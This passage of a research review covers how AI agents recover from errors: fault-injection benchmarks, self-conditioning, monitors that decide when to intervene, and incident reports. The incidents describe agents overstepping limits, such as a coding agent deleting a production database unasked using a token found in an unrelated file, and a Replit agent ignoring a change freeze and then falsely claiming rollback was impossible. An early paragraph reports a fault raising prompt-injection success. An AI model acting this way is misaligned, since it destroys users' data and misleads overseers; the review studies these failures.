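These obvious failures also lengthened the output. Faults increased it by 38.0% overall, and 96.0% of the extra tokens came from runs with endless repetition. Other faults produced fluent, valid actions that were wrong, such as one based on a misread number. Rubey and colleagues replayed across AgentDojo one fault that had made Qwen3.6-27B obey a malicious instruction. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 31% to 43%, while task completion hardly changed (56% and 58%), so a test that measured only task completion would have missed the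 harm. They picked this fault because it was harmful, so it is not typical.

### Wrong actions on screen

Agents' own mistakes are more realistic faults than disabled tools. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built GUI-RobustEval, a benchmark of 1,216 cases, from about 1,500 failed runs on desktop tasks. Experts found the action that caused each failure and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. The software then replays the run up to a set number of steps (the "error depth") after the wrong action, and a new agent takes over with the earlier steps as its history.

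| Agent | Success, depth 1 | Success, depth 3 | Success, depth 5 | Noticed the error at takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| GPT 5.1 with Jedi-7B | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT 5.1 alone | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 33.9% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 15.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% | 5.9% |

(The benchmark also has a depth of 0. Bu and colleagues describe it once as the state right after the wrong action and once as a history with no error, so those scores are hard to interpret.)

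These agents succeeded about a third less often when four more steps followed the error. Bu and colleagues suggest that this happens because the computer's state moves further from the goal and the history of mistakes misleads the agent.

Noticing an error was quite different from fixing it. Adding Jedi-7B, a small model that works out where to click, more than doubled the number of tasks GPT 5.1 completed, but GPT 5.1 noticed about a third of the errors either way, so much of its difficulty was in carrying out the repair. GUI-Owl-7B noticed only 5.9% of errors at takeover but completed more than 5.9% of tasks at every depth, even though Bu and colleagues call awareness a prerequisite for recovery. Some agents may notice the error later, or get past it without diagnosing it, as happened in many ordinary ReInBench runs.

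Hu and colleagues extended this method to a depth of 25 steps, with agents that could see only their 20 most recent screenshots. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered from 29% of its own errors at depth 0, 19% at depth 15 and none at depth 25. Hu and colleagues say that recovery collapses once agents can no longer see the screenshot of the mistake. However, the reported rates imply that the six agents together recovered from only five of 247 states at depth 20 and none of 180 at depth 25. There are too few recoveries to distinguish a collapse from a gradual decline.

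Agents may also need to be told to recover before they try. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), agents that had to recover without explicit instructions rarely attempted it. Even the strongest agents in that comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-CUA, had only a limited ability to restore an earlier state.

### How an agent's errors cause more errors

Wrong steps cluster in ordinary runs, but that could be because difficult tasks produce many errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ruled out this explanation by writing the errors into the model's history themselves.

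The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, it gets one of the words and must add its number to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B without written reasoning, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

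Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so a wrong earlier total did not automatically make the next answer wrong. If the history gave a total of 40 when the true total was 37, and the next word was worth 5, then 45 counted as correct.

Sinha and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in models' conversation histories. When the history had no errors, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone was not a problem for them. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Smaller models were less accurate both when the history was longer and when it contained more errors. Because the researchers controlled the errors, this is good evidence that mistakes in a model's context cause further mistakes, an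 effect they call self-conditioning.

This probably happens because language models learn mostly by predicting what comes next in a text, and a text full of wrong sums is more likely to continue with another wrong sum. The same tendency helps when a user gives the model correct answers to imitate.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations, and because these models don't see their reasoning from earlier turns. For models without reasoning, deleting old turns helped, but asking them to check their previous answers did not fully solve the problem.

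Reasoning models may still be harmed by their own history. In the addition task, a wrong total gives a model no reason to get the next addition wrong. But an agent's history may contain a false belief, such as that a file is already in the right folder, and a capable model may reason correctly from it to another mistake. The full record of a failed run did the most harm on Recovery-Bench, where several of the models could reason. Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed agent runs and estimated that 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. They based these estimates on their own reading of other researchers' notes, without a controlled comparison.

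Repairing the damage from an error may not restore an agent's earlier chance of success. An agent that has restored a deleted file still has the deletion in its context, so it may be more likely to go wrong than an agent that never deleted the file.

### Does recoverability follow a law?

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, propose a single number for how well an agent copes with failing tools. They give each step a loss of 1 if it ends in an unresolved tool failure, plus a smaller amount for the tokens used. The total loss L adds these up over a run and gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the one before. Expected Recovery Regret is the agent's average loss minus that of the best possible policy:

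ERR(π) = L(π) − L(π*)

Nobody knows the best possible policy, so regret is hard to measure. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu claim that one can predict it from an efficiency score that needs only the success rate and the cost C, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

efficiency score = success rate / (1 + 0.5C)

predicted regret = 10 × (1 − efficiency score)

The factor of 10 is 1/(1 − 0.9). An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs at a cost of 0.2 has an efficiency score of 0.73 and a predicted regret of 2.7.

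They tested the formula on open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and several recovery methods, and report that its predictions were within 5% of the observed regret. The last column below shows how much each observed regret exceeds the lowest.

| Recovery method | Efficiency score | Predicted regret | Reported regret | Reported regret minus the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.312 | 6.88 | 7.17 | 5.30 |
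| ToolBench | 0.504 | 4.96 | 5.02 | 3.15 |
| ToolReflect | 0.577 | 4.23 | 4.31 | 2.44 |
| CRITIC | 0.661 | 3.39 | 3.45 | 1.58 |
| FORTIFY | 0.814 | 1.86 | 1.87 | 0 |

The close fit is hard to reconcile with how the paper defines observed regret. Because the best possible policy is unknown, Vuddanti and Chittiprolu compare each method with the best one they tested, which should have a regret of 0. But FORTIFY, which has the lowest regret in the table, is listed at 1.87. If the last column shows regret as the paper defines it, the formula's predictions for the other four methods are between 30% and 115% too high, and its prediction for FORTIFY is 1.86 instead of 0. It would still predict the differences between methods well.

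Even that is less impressive than it sounds, because the regret and the efficiency score both include failures and token costs, so some relationship between them is almost inevitable. The mathematics also gives only an upper limit on regret. Turning that limit into a prediction requires an approximation that Vuddanti and Chittiprolu have checked only in aggregate.

"Law" therefore seems too strong, even in the paper's modest sense of a regularity that holds under stated conditions. Those conditions include tools that fail in the same way throughout, a limited loss at each step, and repairs that do not permanently change the agent or its surroundings. They exclude cases where an agent deletes the only copy of something, and agents whose past errors make new ones more likely. The success rate in the formula also covers whole runs, whether or not anything went wrong, so an agent that never needed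 to recover would score well.

### High agreement with almost no recovery

An evaluator may want to know which response to a failure works best, such as retrying or handing the task to a new agent. The evaluator can check that the answer is stable by comparing the responses again to see whether the same one wins. Xu and colleagues call this check set agreement and show that it cannot distinguish responses that usually work from those that usually fail.

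Suppose response A succeeds 90% of the time and response B succeeds 80% of the time, and the evaluator tries each once. In another case, the rates are 20% and 10%.

| Success rates of A and B | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.74 |

Each result has the same probability in both cases, so two independent comparisons agree 0.18² + 0.08² + 0.74² = 59% of the time in either case. More trials don't help, because the winner depends only on how many more successes A has than B, and that difference has the same distribution in both cases. The same holds for any pair of rates (p₁, p₂) and its mirror image (1 − p₂, 1 − p₁). Reporting the average success rate, here 0.85 or 0.15, removes the ambiguity.

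This happened in the Recovery-Bench runs with GPT-5.6 models. For Luna, comparisons based on one run per response agreed 85.4% of the time, and whenever they agreed, all the responses had failed. New runs succeeded 1.3% of the time when models and responses were chosen by agreement, compared with 6.5% when they were chosen by average result. Letta's ranking uses success rates, so this problem doesn't affect it.

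Even with success rates, confirming small differences takes many runs. Xu and colleagues give a cautious rule for deciding which of two responses is better. At 95% confidence, the rule requires about 880 runs of each response if the observed gap is 10 percentage points. Few agent evaluations are anywhere near that size.

### Are injected faults too easy to notice?

Injected faults allow a fair comparison and can show what caused a failure. The main doubt is that many are easy to notice. A disabled function returns an error message, and a malformed call visibly does nothing, whereas agents' own mistakes often leave the screen looking normal.

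Hu and colleagues' data suggest that agents recover more often from errors they can easily see. Slips such as wrong clicks usually show up on the next screen, and agents that took over right after their own mistake recovered from 33 of 118 slips (28%). They recovered from only 15 of the 501 other errors (3%), and none of those 15 were planning errors. A benchmark made up mostly of slips would therefore greatly overstate how often these agents recover from their ordinary failures. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of visibility, since a bad plan may be harder to repair even after the agent has noticed it.

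Bu and colleagues trained a small model on 100,000 examples, of which 10,000 showed people reflecting on their own mistakes. The model completed 11.5% of the GUI-RobustEval tasks. When they replaced those 10,000 examples with reflections on agents' mistakes, it completed 19.5%. Some advantage was to be expected because the benchmark consists of agents' mistakes, but errors that people make or design are evidently a poor substitute for agents' own.

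Replaying real failures avoids obvious faults, but if every agent starts from the same mistake, most of them inherit a history that another agent wrote. An agent may find it easier to doubt another's reasoning than its own, just as robot policies in RoboTwin often recovered from states that another policy had reached and could not recover from. GUI-RobustEval also has to convert each history into the new agent's format, which may put some agents at a disadvantage. Hu and colleagues let agents continue from their own failures, so each agent kept its own history, but the agents no longer shared a starting point.

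Most of these tests score only whether the agent finishes the task. *RealGUINoise* (2026) adds 42 kinds of disturbance to ordinary interfaces and measures both safety and completion in seven agents. The disturbances led to more unsafe actions and changed what the agents did along the way, even in runs that completed the task.

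## Paired runs from the same state: when intervening helps

Tests with injected faults show whether an agent recovers, but a monitor has to decide whether to intervene, and an ordinary run can't show whether it decided correctly. An agent that succeeds after the monitor interrupts might have succeeded anyway, and one that fails without an interruption might have failed even with help.

To test whether intervening helps, researchers run an agent to a chosen point, save its state and history, and continue from there twice, once with help and once without. Everything before that point is identical, so any difference in the result comes from the help or from chance after the split.

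### Rescue, harm and intervention value

A pair of branches can end in four ways:

| | Succeeds with help | Fails with help |
|---|---|---|
| Fails alone | Rescue | No change |
| Succeeds alone | No change | Harm |

The terms "rescue" and "harm" come from *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). "Harm" here means a spoiled task, not lasting damage. The average effect of helping is the rescue rate minus the harm rate, so it can hide how often help does harm. Help that rescues 5 runs in 100 and harms none has the same average effect as help that rescues 30 and harms 25.

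To include costs, let h be the run so far and U the utility of the final result, minus whatever the help costs. Then

intervention value(h) = E[U | intervene at h] − E[U | continue from h]

A monitor that can only intervene or stay silent should intervene when the intervention advantage, as some researchers call it, is positive. This advantage depends on the help available as well as on the agent, so predicting whether the agent will recover on its own, as ReCoF does, is not enough to decide when to intervene.

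### Two runs with the same risk

Suppose success scores 1, failure −1 and stopping early 0, and handing the task to a stronger model subtracts 0.05. Two household agents each have an 80% risk of failure if they continue. Agent A is searching the wrong room with plenty of steps left, and a stronger model would succeed 90% of the time. Agent B has almost run out of steps, so a stronger model would do no better than B.

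| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure risk if the agent continues | 80% | 80% |
| Expected utility of continuing | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Expected utility of handing off | 0.75 | −0.65 |
| Utility of stopping | 0 | 0 |
| Intervention value of a handoff | 1.35 | −0.05 |

The monitor should hand off A's task and stop B, for an average utility of 0.375. But a monitor that is given only the risk has to treat both agents alike. Its best option is to hand off both tasks, for an average of 0.05. Better calibration wouldn't help, because 80% is already correct for both agents and any recalibration would give them both the same new number.

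In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) prove when a score is good enough to decide whether to intervene. If the only options are to continue or intervene, the score must determine whether the intervention value is positive or negative, unless it is zero. A threshold on the score works only if, in addition, intervening never hurts above the threshold and never helps below it.

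A threshold on failure risk is enough to decide when to intervene if help works equally well in every state. If a handoff is always worth 0.75, and continuing is worth 1 − 2p at failure risk p, the monitor should hand off whenever p is above 12.5%. Lin and colleagues mention that a threshold on calibrated risk is also optimal in the setting of Chow's rule, a classic result for a single decision in which declining to answer has a fixed penalty. But agents make many decisions in a row, and help works better in some states than in others.

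The highest risk scores may go to the runs that are hardest to save. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, illustrate this with a coding agent that solves 90% of easy issues and 10% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Hard issues account for 90% of its failures, but a retry fixes just 10% of those. The remaining failures are bad luck on easy issues, and a retry fixes 90% of them. An alarm that goes off on hard issues therefore catches most failures but misses the ones that a retry would usually fix.

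Real predictors behaved much like this alarm. Shi and Assunção studied runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. A score based only on how often other models failed an issue had an AUROC of 0.92. Predictors that used the first 20 steps of the run had AUROCs of 0.62–0.63, and added nothing measurable once the issue's difficulty and the model were known. These predictors were simple text classifiers and one small language model, so a stronger monitor might extract more information from the run.

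### Training a monitor on what help achieves

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a monitor does better when trained to predict the results of intervening rather than the risk of failure. Their agents, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, had 20 steps for each task in ALFWorld. The researchers replayed each run to a chosen step and discarded any replay that did not match the original. From there they tried three options: letting the agent continue, handing over to the simulator's expert planner, and quitting. They used the outcomes to train small statistical models, which receive only the run so far as input when in use.

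Utilities were as in the example above, with a further penalty of 0.01 per step. Regret here is how far the monitor's choice fell short of the best of the three branches. In the main comparison, only the predicted quantity changed, while the inputs, model type and method of setting thresholds stayed the same. The last row needed a different decision rule because it uses two predictions. The second column of results comes from a separate set of runs, copied at six points spread over each run.

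| What the monitor learned to predict | Regret, main test | Regret, six points per run |
|---|---|---|
| Failure if the agent continues | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Intervention value | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Success after a handoff | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Utility of a handoff | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Utilities of continuing and of a handoff | 0.069 | 0.095 |

Regret fell from 0.51 to 0.09 when the target changed from failure to the utility of a handoff. Nothing else changed, so this is strong evidence that the failure score was the wrong target. Among states with a predicted risk above 0.7, handing off was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%, and the two were mixed across the whole range. Recalibrating the agent's stated confidence cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret at 0.318.

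Predicting the intervention value itself worked less well than predicting the utility of a handoff, probably because the monitor could also quit. The intervention value is near zero both when the agent is about to succeed alone and when nobody can succeed. The monitor should let the agent continue in the first case and quit in the second, but it can't distinguish them by the intervention value alone.

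The planner was an almost ideal helper. When Zhang and colleagues randomized up to 40% of its moves, learning from handoffs still beat learning from failures. But when the planner stopped after two steps, the monitor that predicted the utility of a handoff did worse than the one that predicted failure (0.316 against 0.232, where lower is better). A monitor that predicted the utility of both handing off and continuing still did best, at 0.106. These variants had only six repetitions each, but they suggest that a monitor needs an estimate for each of its options.

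### An online test with a stronger model

Copied branches show the effect of a single decision, but a monitor in use decides again after every step. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran their monitors live on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over after a handoff.

| Policy | Handed off | Succeeded | Failed | Quit | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 0% | 24% | 76% | 0% | −0.719 |
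| Always hand off | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% | −0.391 |
| Act on failure risk | 48% | 37% | 36% | 27% | −0.146 |
| Act on predicted results of each option | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% | 0.020 |

The monitor that learned from interventions handed off less often than the risk-based monitor and succeeded more often. It also succeeded more often than handing off every task did, which is possible if the small agents and GPT-5.4 can each complete some tasks that the other can't.

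The result is less impressive when measured by utility. A monitor that quit every task after one step would score −0.010, only 0.030 below the best policy, because a failure lowers utility as much as a success raises it. The two monitors in the live test also differed in their inputs as well as their training targets. The better one used the full set of features about the run, while the other used a single score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much of the gain came from better handoffs rather than better decisions to quit.

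Gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks, where intervening meant having the same model check its work and answer again. Regret fell from 0.423 to 0.394 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 0.436 to 0.417 on HotpotQA, though the HotpotQA drop could be due to chance. To find out why the gains were small, Zhang and colleagues replaced the second answer with the correct one and retrained the monitors. The advantage over risk-based decisions rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K, but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on HotpotQA. The small gain on GSM8K is probably due to the weak intervention. On HotpotQA, the risk score may already contain most of the information needed to decide when to intervene.

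### When help disrupts agents that were doing well

Intervening in an agent's run can make its performance worse, even when the intervention is based on accurate predictions of failure. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic that predicts failure from a partial run. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. When the critic put the probability of failure above 0.6, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The harness could intervene up to three times per run.

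Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails alone, r the share of those failures that the critic turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The critic helps only if p, the agent's failure rate, is greater than d/(r + d), where r is the share of failures the critic repairs and d is the share of successes it disrupts. Suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks, and the critic repairs 40% of the failures and disrupts 20% of the successes. The critic then adds 12 percentage points to the success rate and removes 14. With these values of r and d, it would help only an agent that failed more than a third of its tasks.

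On HotpotQA, where the agents usually succeed, undoing actions gave these results:

| Agent | Success alone | Success with critic | Tasks rescued | Tasks disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 7.7% | 10.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 68.7% | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 4.0% | 29.5% |

(The rescued share is the gain that Vasudev and colleagues calculate for a critic that intervened only in runs that would fail, and the disrupted share follows from the other columns.)

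Perfect prediction would have gained only 4 to 8 points here. On ALFWorld, where the agents failed at least 84% of the time, the real critic's best gains were 0.5 to 2.8 points. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the limit is about 1 to 3 points, which fits their ALFWorld results but is lower than their own figures for perfect prediction. Both limits apply to these two simple kinds of help, and a handoff to a stronger model could have a much higher one.

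On HotpotQA, the disruption came from interventions in the first two steps of runs where the agent already had the right answer. After one rollback, the agent would often drop that answer and start a needless search, which set off more alarms. Interrupting the agent at all mattered more than when the interruption happened. In one comparison, Qwen succeeded on 57% of tasks when left alone, 51% with the critic, and 49% when the harness interrupted it just as often but at random moments.

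But these were separate runs of the same tasks rather than branches from one state, so some apparent rescues and disruptions are luck. Vasudev and colleagues calculate that running Qwen twice and keeping the better result would gain 11 points. About 11% of tasks therefore fail in one ordinary run and succeed in the next, more than the 7.7% the critic seemed to rescue. Only MiniMax's collapse is clearly too large to be chance.

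Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without a critic before deciding whether to deploy it. In their pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen failed 89% of tasks, and the critic repaired 12% of the failures but disrupted 56% of the successes. At those rates, a critic helps if the agent fails more than 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) = 82% of tasks, so it should help Qwen. On all 202 tasks, the best version raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

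A pilot is a sensible precaution, but the formula adds little to it. If p, r and d all come from the same pilot, p exceeds the threshold exactly when the success rate went up, so comparing the two success rates gives the same answer. The formula would be useful for predicting results at a different failure rate, but its prediction here was poor. Qwen failed 94% of the full set of tasks, and at that rate the pilot's figures imply a gain of 8 points. The advice is also sensitive to the estimated repair rate. If that rate were 6% instead of 12%, the threshold would be 90% and the advice would be not to deploy.

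### Deciding when to refresh an observation

Xiao and colleagues branched runs from identical states, using Qwen3-14B in ALFWorld. A quarter of the way through each run, they changed what the agent saw but not the simulated household itself. The observation was either one or two actions out of date or missing its content. After 0, 1, 2 or 4 further actions, they split the run into two branches. In one, the harness refreshed the agent's view with an extra "look" command, and in the other, the agent carried on without the refresh.

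On 106 tasks, an immediate refresh after a two-step-old observation rescued 17 runs and harmed 10. When the observation had been correct all along, a refresh rescued 2 runs and harmed 6. A repetition on 100 other tasks found effects in the same direction, but they were smaller and could have been due to chance.

Most of the benefit remained even when the agent could not see the new information. In a further test on 67 tasks, Xiao and colleagues sent the "look" command but hid the reply from the agent. The ordinary refresh raised success by 13.4 points and the hidden-reply version by 10.5. Eight of the ten tasks rescued by the ordinary refresh were also rescued without the reply. Asking the agent to replan gained only 1.5 points. The experiment shows that an intervention can help for a reason other than the one its designers intended, but it does not identify the cause. Perhaps an extra turn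 breaks a repetitive pattern.

The paired outcomes then trained a rule for deciding when to refresh. It estimates three probabilities from signs such as repeated actions and lack of progress: that the agent has received a faulty observation, that it will succeed if it continues (p₀), and that it will succeed after a refresh (p₁). It combines the last two into a score that counts harm twice:

score = (1 − p₀) p₁ − 2 p₀ (1 − p₁)

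The harness checks the run 1, 2 and 4 actions after the changed observation. It refreshes once, at the first check where all of these hold:

- at least one action has passed since the changed observation
- the probability of a faulty observation is at least 0.876
- the probability of failure without a refresh is at least 0.052
- the score is at least 0

If p₀ is 0.6 and p₁ is 0.8, the score is 0.32 − 0.24 = 0.08, so the harness allows a refresh. If p₀ is 0.8 and p₁ is 0.85, the score is 0.17 − 0.24 = −0.07, so the harness leaves the agent alone, although a refresh would slightly raise its chance of success.

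Xiao and colleagues tested the rule on 75 new tasks, each under four conditions, for 300 runs in all. Success rose from 70.33% to 73.33%, with 11 rescues and 2 harms. Nine of the rescues and both harms occurred when the observation was two steps old. The rule never triggered a refresh when the observation was correct.

This is decent evidence that selective refreshing helps, but not that estimating its value beats detecting faults. A detector that refreshed about as often, without predicting the result, had 6 rescues and no harms. Its gain was 2.00 points, one point less than the gain from estimating value, and that difference could be chance. If each harm counts double, as in the rule, the totals are 7 for estimating value and 6 for the detector. The test also gave the harness information it would not normally have, because the checks were timed from the moment of the fault. Three-quarters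 of the runs contained a fault.

### The same alarm with different help

How much an alarm improves an agent's success rate should depend on the help that follows it. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found this with coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. A monitor stopped runs that looked likely to fail, at a setting meant to stop about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. Restarting the stopped runs from scratch raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%. When the new run could inspect and reuse the code edits from the interrupted one, the success rate reached 71.8%.

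*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured the same dependence with 128,340 branches from saved states of simulated robot arms. A state counted as recoverable if the estimated chance of success from it was at least 50%. Of one policy's 66 failed runs, 14 contained a recoverable state if the policy just continued, and 34 did if a scripted manoeuvre (pause, let go and pull back) was also available. For a deliberately weakened version of the policy, the same manoeuvre reduced the number from 50 of 51 failed runs to 43.

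They also worked out how many false alarms a monitor can afford if its only response is to stop the robot and start again. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and that of a typical successful run at 0.1. Stopping a doomed run at its first step then saves about 0.23, while resetting a good run wastes about 1.3. Since only 14% of runs failed, the two balance when the false-alarm rate f satisfies

0.14 × 0.23 ≈ 0.86 × f × 1.3

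which gives f of about 2.8%, even for a monitor that catches every failure immediately. A real monitor, which watched for lack of movement, caught 88% of failures, on average more than halfway through the time limit. Its break-even rate was 1.0%, and its actual false-alarm rate was 7.3%. On the two strong policies, none of the monitors was shown to cost less than never intervening.

That conclusion depends on how much harm a failure does. Every failed run in this test was a timeout, so an alarm could save only time. A monitor that stopped a robot from breaking something could be worth using even with many more false alarms.

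### What copied runs leave out

A copied state does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the same model may continue differently each time. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) rebuilt the state of coding runs and let the same model continue at the setting meant to make its output repeatable. The rebuilt state was exact in 707 of 708 cases, but one model departed from its original actions in more than 90% of the continuations and another in about half, apparently because of how the server ran each model. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that commercial hosted models also vary at this setting, whereas a local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed replays exactly.

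A single pair of branches can therefore show a "rescue" that is only luck. One remedy is to add a second branch without help and count how often the two branches without help end differently. Another is to repeat each branch. Zhang and colleagues ran both branches five times from each of 72 ALFWorld states. The best action changed in three states and the monitor's advantage stayed almost the same, so luck matters less to their averages than to any single decision.

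Branching is also slow. Running both continuations took about twice as long as running one, and replaying to points in the middle of a run took 4 to 17 hours per repetition of the experiment. In a separate test with four options, Zhang and colleagues branched only where the monitor's predictions were least certain, and kept 92% of the gain with a quarter of the extra branches.

The evidence is narrow. Zhang's and Xiao's branching studies of language agents both got their main results in ALFWorld, from agents with 7 to 14 billion parameters that often failed. A current leading model would fail far fewer of these tasks, so intervening could rescue fewer runs and would risk disrupting more successful ones. Each study also tested only one or two kinds of help at a time, so nobody knows how a monitor would choose among a hint, a rollback, a handoff and a question to the user.

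The hardest limit to overcome is that researchers can start paired runs only from states they can restore, which rules out live websites and messages to real people. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, also lists hidden state as an obstacle to such comparisons. A sandbox can imitate sending a contract to the wrong client, but someone still has to judge how much harm the disclosure would have caused. In ALFWorld, quitting had a value of zero whatever the agent had already done, and neither branching study of language agents included a separate penalty for lasting damage.

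## Incidents in which the damage could not be undone

A task-success benchmark gives the same score to a coding agent that gives up at a login problem and to one that deletes a company's database while trying to fix the same problem. Incident reports show how much the damage depends on things outside the agent.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described what happened the next day:

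1. The agent was doing a routine job in staging, the copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deletions.
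4. It sent one delete command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the live database, and the backups of the volume disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only staging. This is weak evidence about why it acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards whatever the real cause was. If the explanation is right, the agent was too confident about which system the volume belonged to, but measuring that confidence would still not have shown where Railway kept the backups.

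PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. On Saturday, rental companies had customers at the counter but no record of their bookings, so Crane spent the day helping them rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway restored the data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say this happened within 30 minutes of the two making contact. That figure understates the delay, since Crane had publicly alerted Cooper about two days earlier, within ten minutes of the deletion. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps extra copies off site in case of a disaster, and that PocketOS has all its data again. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a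 Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* states that a three-month gap remained, but this probably refers to the earlier restoration from the old backup.

On Saturday, Crane had good reason to call the deletion R4 on Waghmare and Sufi's scale of reversibility, meaning that nobody could undo it. By Sunday it was R3, meaning that it could be undone with outside help. The agent could not have repaired the damage on either day because it had no access to the off-site copies. The recovery did not undo the weekend's disruption to the rental companies.

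### The same mistake with a different safety net

Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours so that customers could change their minds. The older API command that the agent used had no such delay. A week later, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that API deletions now had the same delay.

The delay does not cover every way of losing a database. An SQL command had erased a business's bookings and financial records from inside the database when docrocket-mad asked for the kind of rescue that PocketOS had received, in the Railway support forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Nobody in the thread mentions an AI agent. The reply was that Railway's safeguards protect against the loss of a volume, and here the volume was intact.

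| How the data was lost | Who could restore it |
|---|---|
| Volume deleted in the dashboard | The customer, within 48 hours |
| Volume deleted through the API, April 2026 | Railway, from its off-site copies |
| Volume deleted through the API, after the change | The customer, within 48 hours |
| Contents erased by an SQL command | The customer, if it had set up backups |

An agent could be equally confident in all four rows, but the chance that the error stays unrepaired varies from row to row. If the volume had held only test data, the same command would have wasted about an hour of a developer's time.

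A permission check would have stopped the agent before it deleted anything. Crane claims that every Railway token carried full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the token-creation page made the broadest one the easiest to get. The Daily WTF, a site about software blunders, also faults PocketOS for keeping the token in its code. Security analysts quoted in IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) blame the failure on human design choices, because the agent had credentials that authorised the deletion and the same interface controlled the backups.

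### A rollback that the agent called impossible

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, whose tools let people build software by describing it, deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, because the agent could still change the database.

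The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and wrote in a post, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work" (reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, 2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation.

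The deletion was easy to reverse, but the agent's false report could have made it permanent. Someone who believed it might have started rebuilding the records by hand or let the backups expire. Lemkin told Fortune that the lesson was to challenge such statements.

Replit responded by separating the development database from the live one. It has also changed how rollback works. According to documentation quoted by The Stack at the time, a rollback included database changes. Under Replit's current documentation, a rollback leaves the database alone unless the user selects it, and a live database needs a separate restore. The agent's statement was wrong in 2025 but would be roughly right about a default rollback today, so an agent needs current documentation to know what it can undo.

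### A lost television season

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing its sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* a month before its premiere (summarised in Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). The production company had allegedly given the agent access to the server that held the edited episodes, and hundreds of days of work were reportedly lost. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown.

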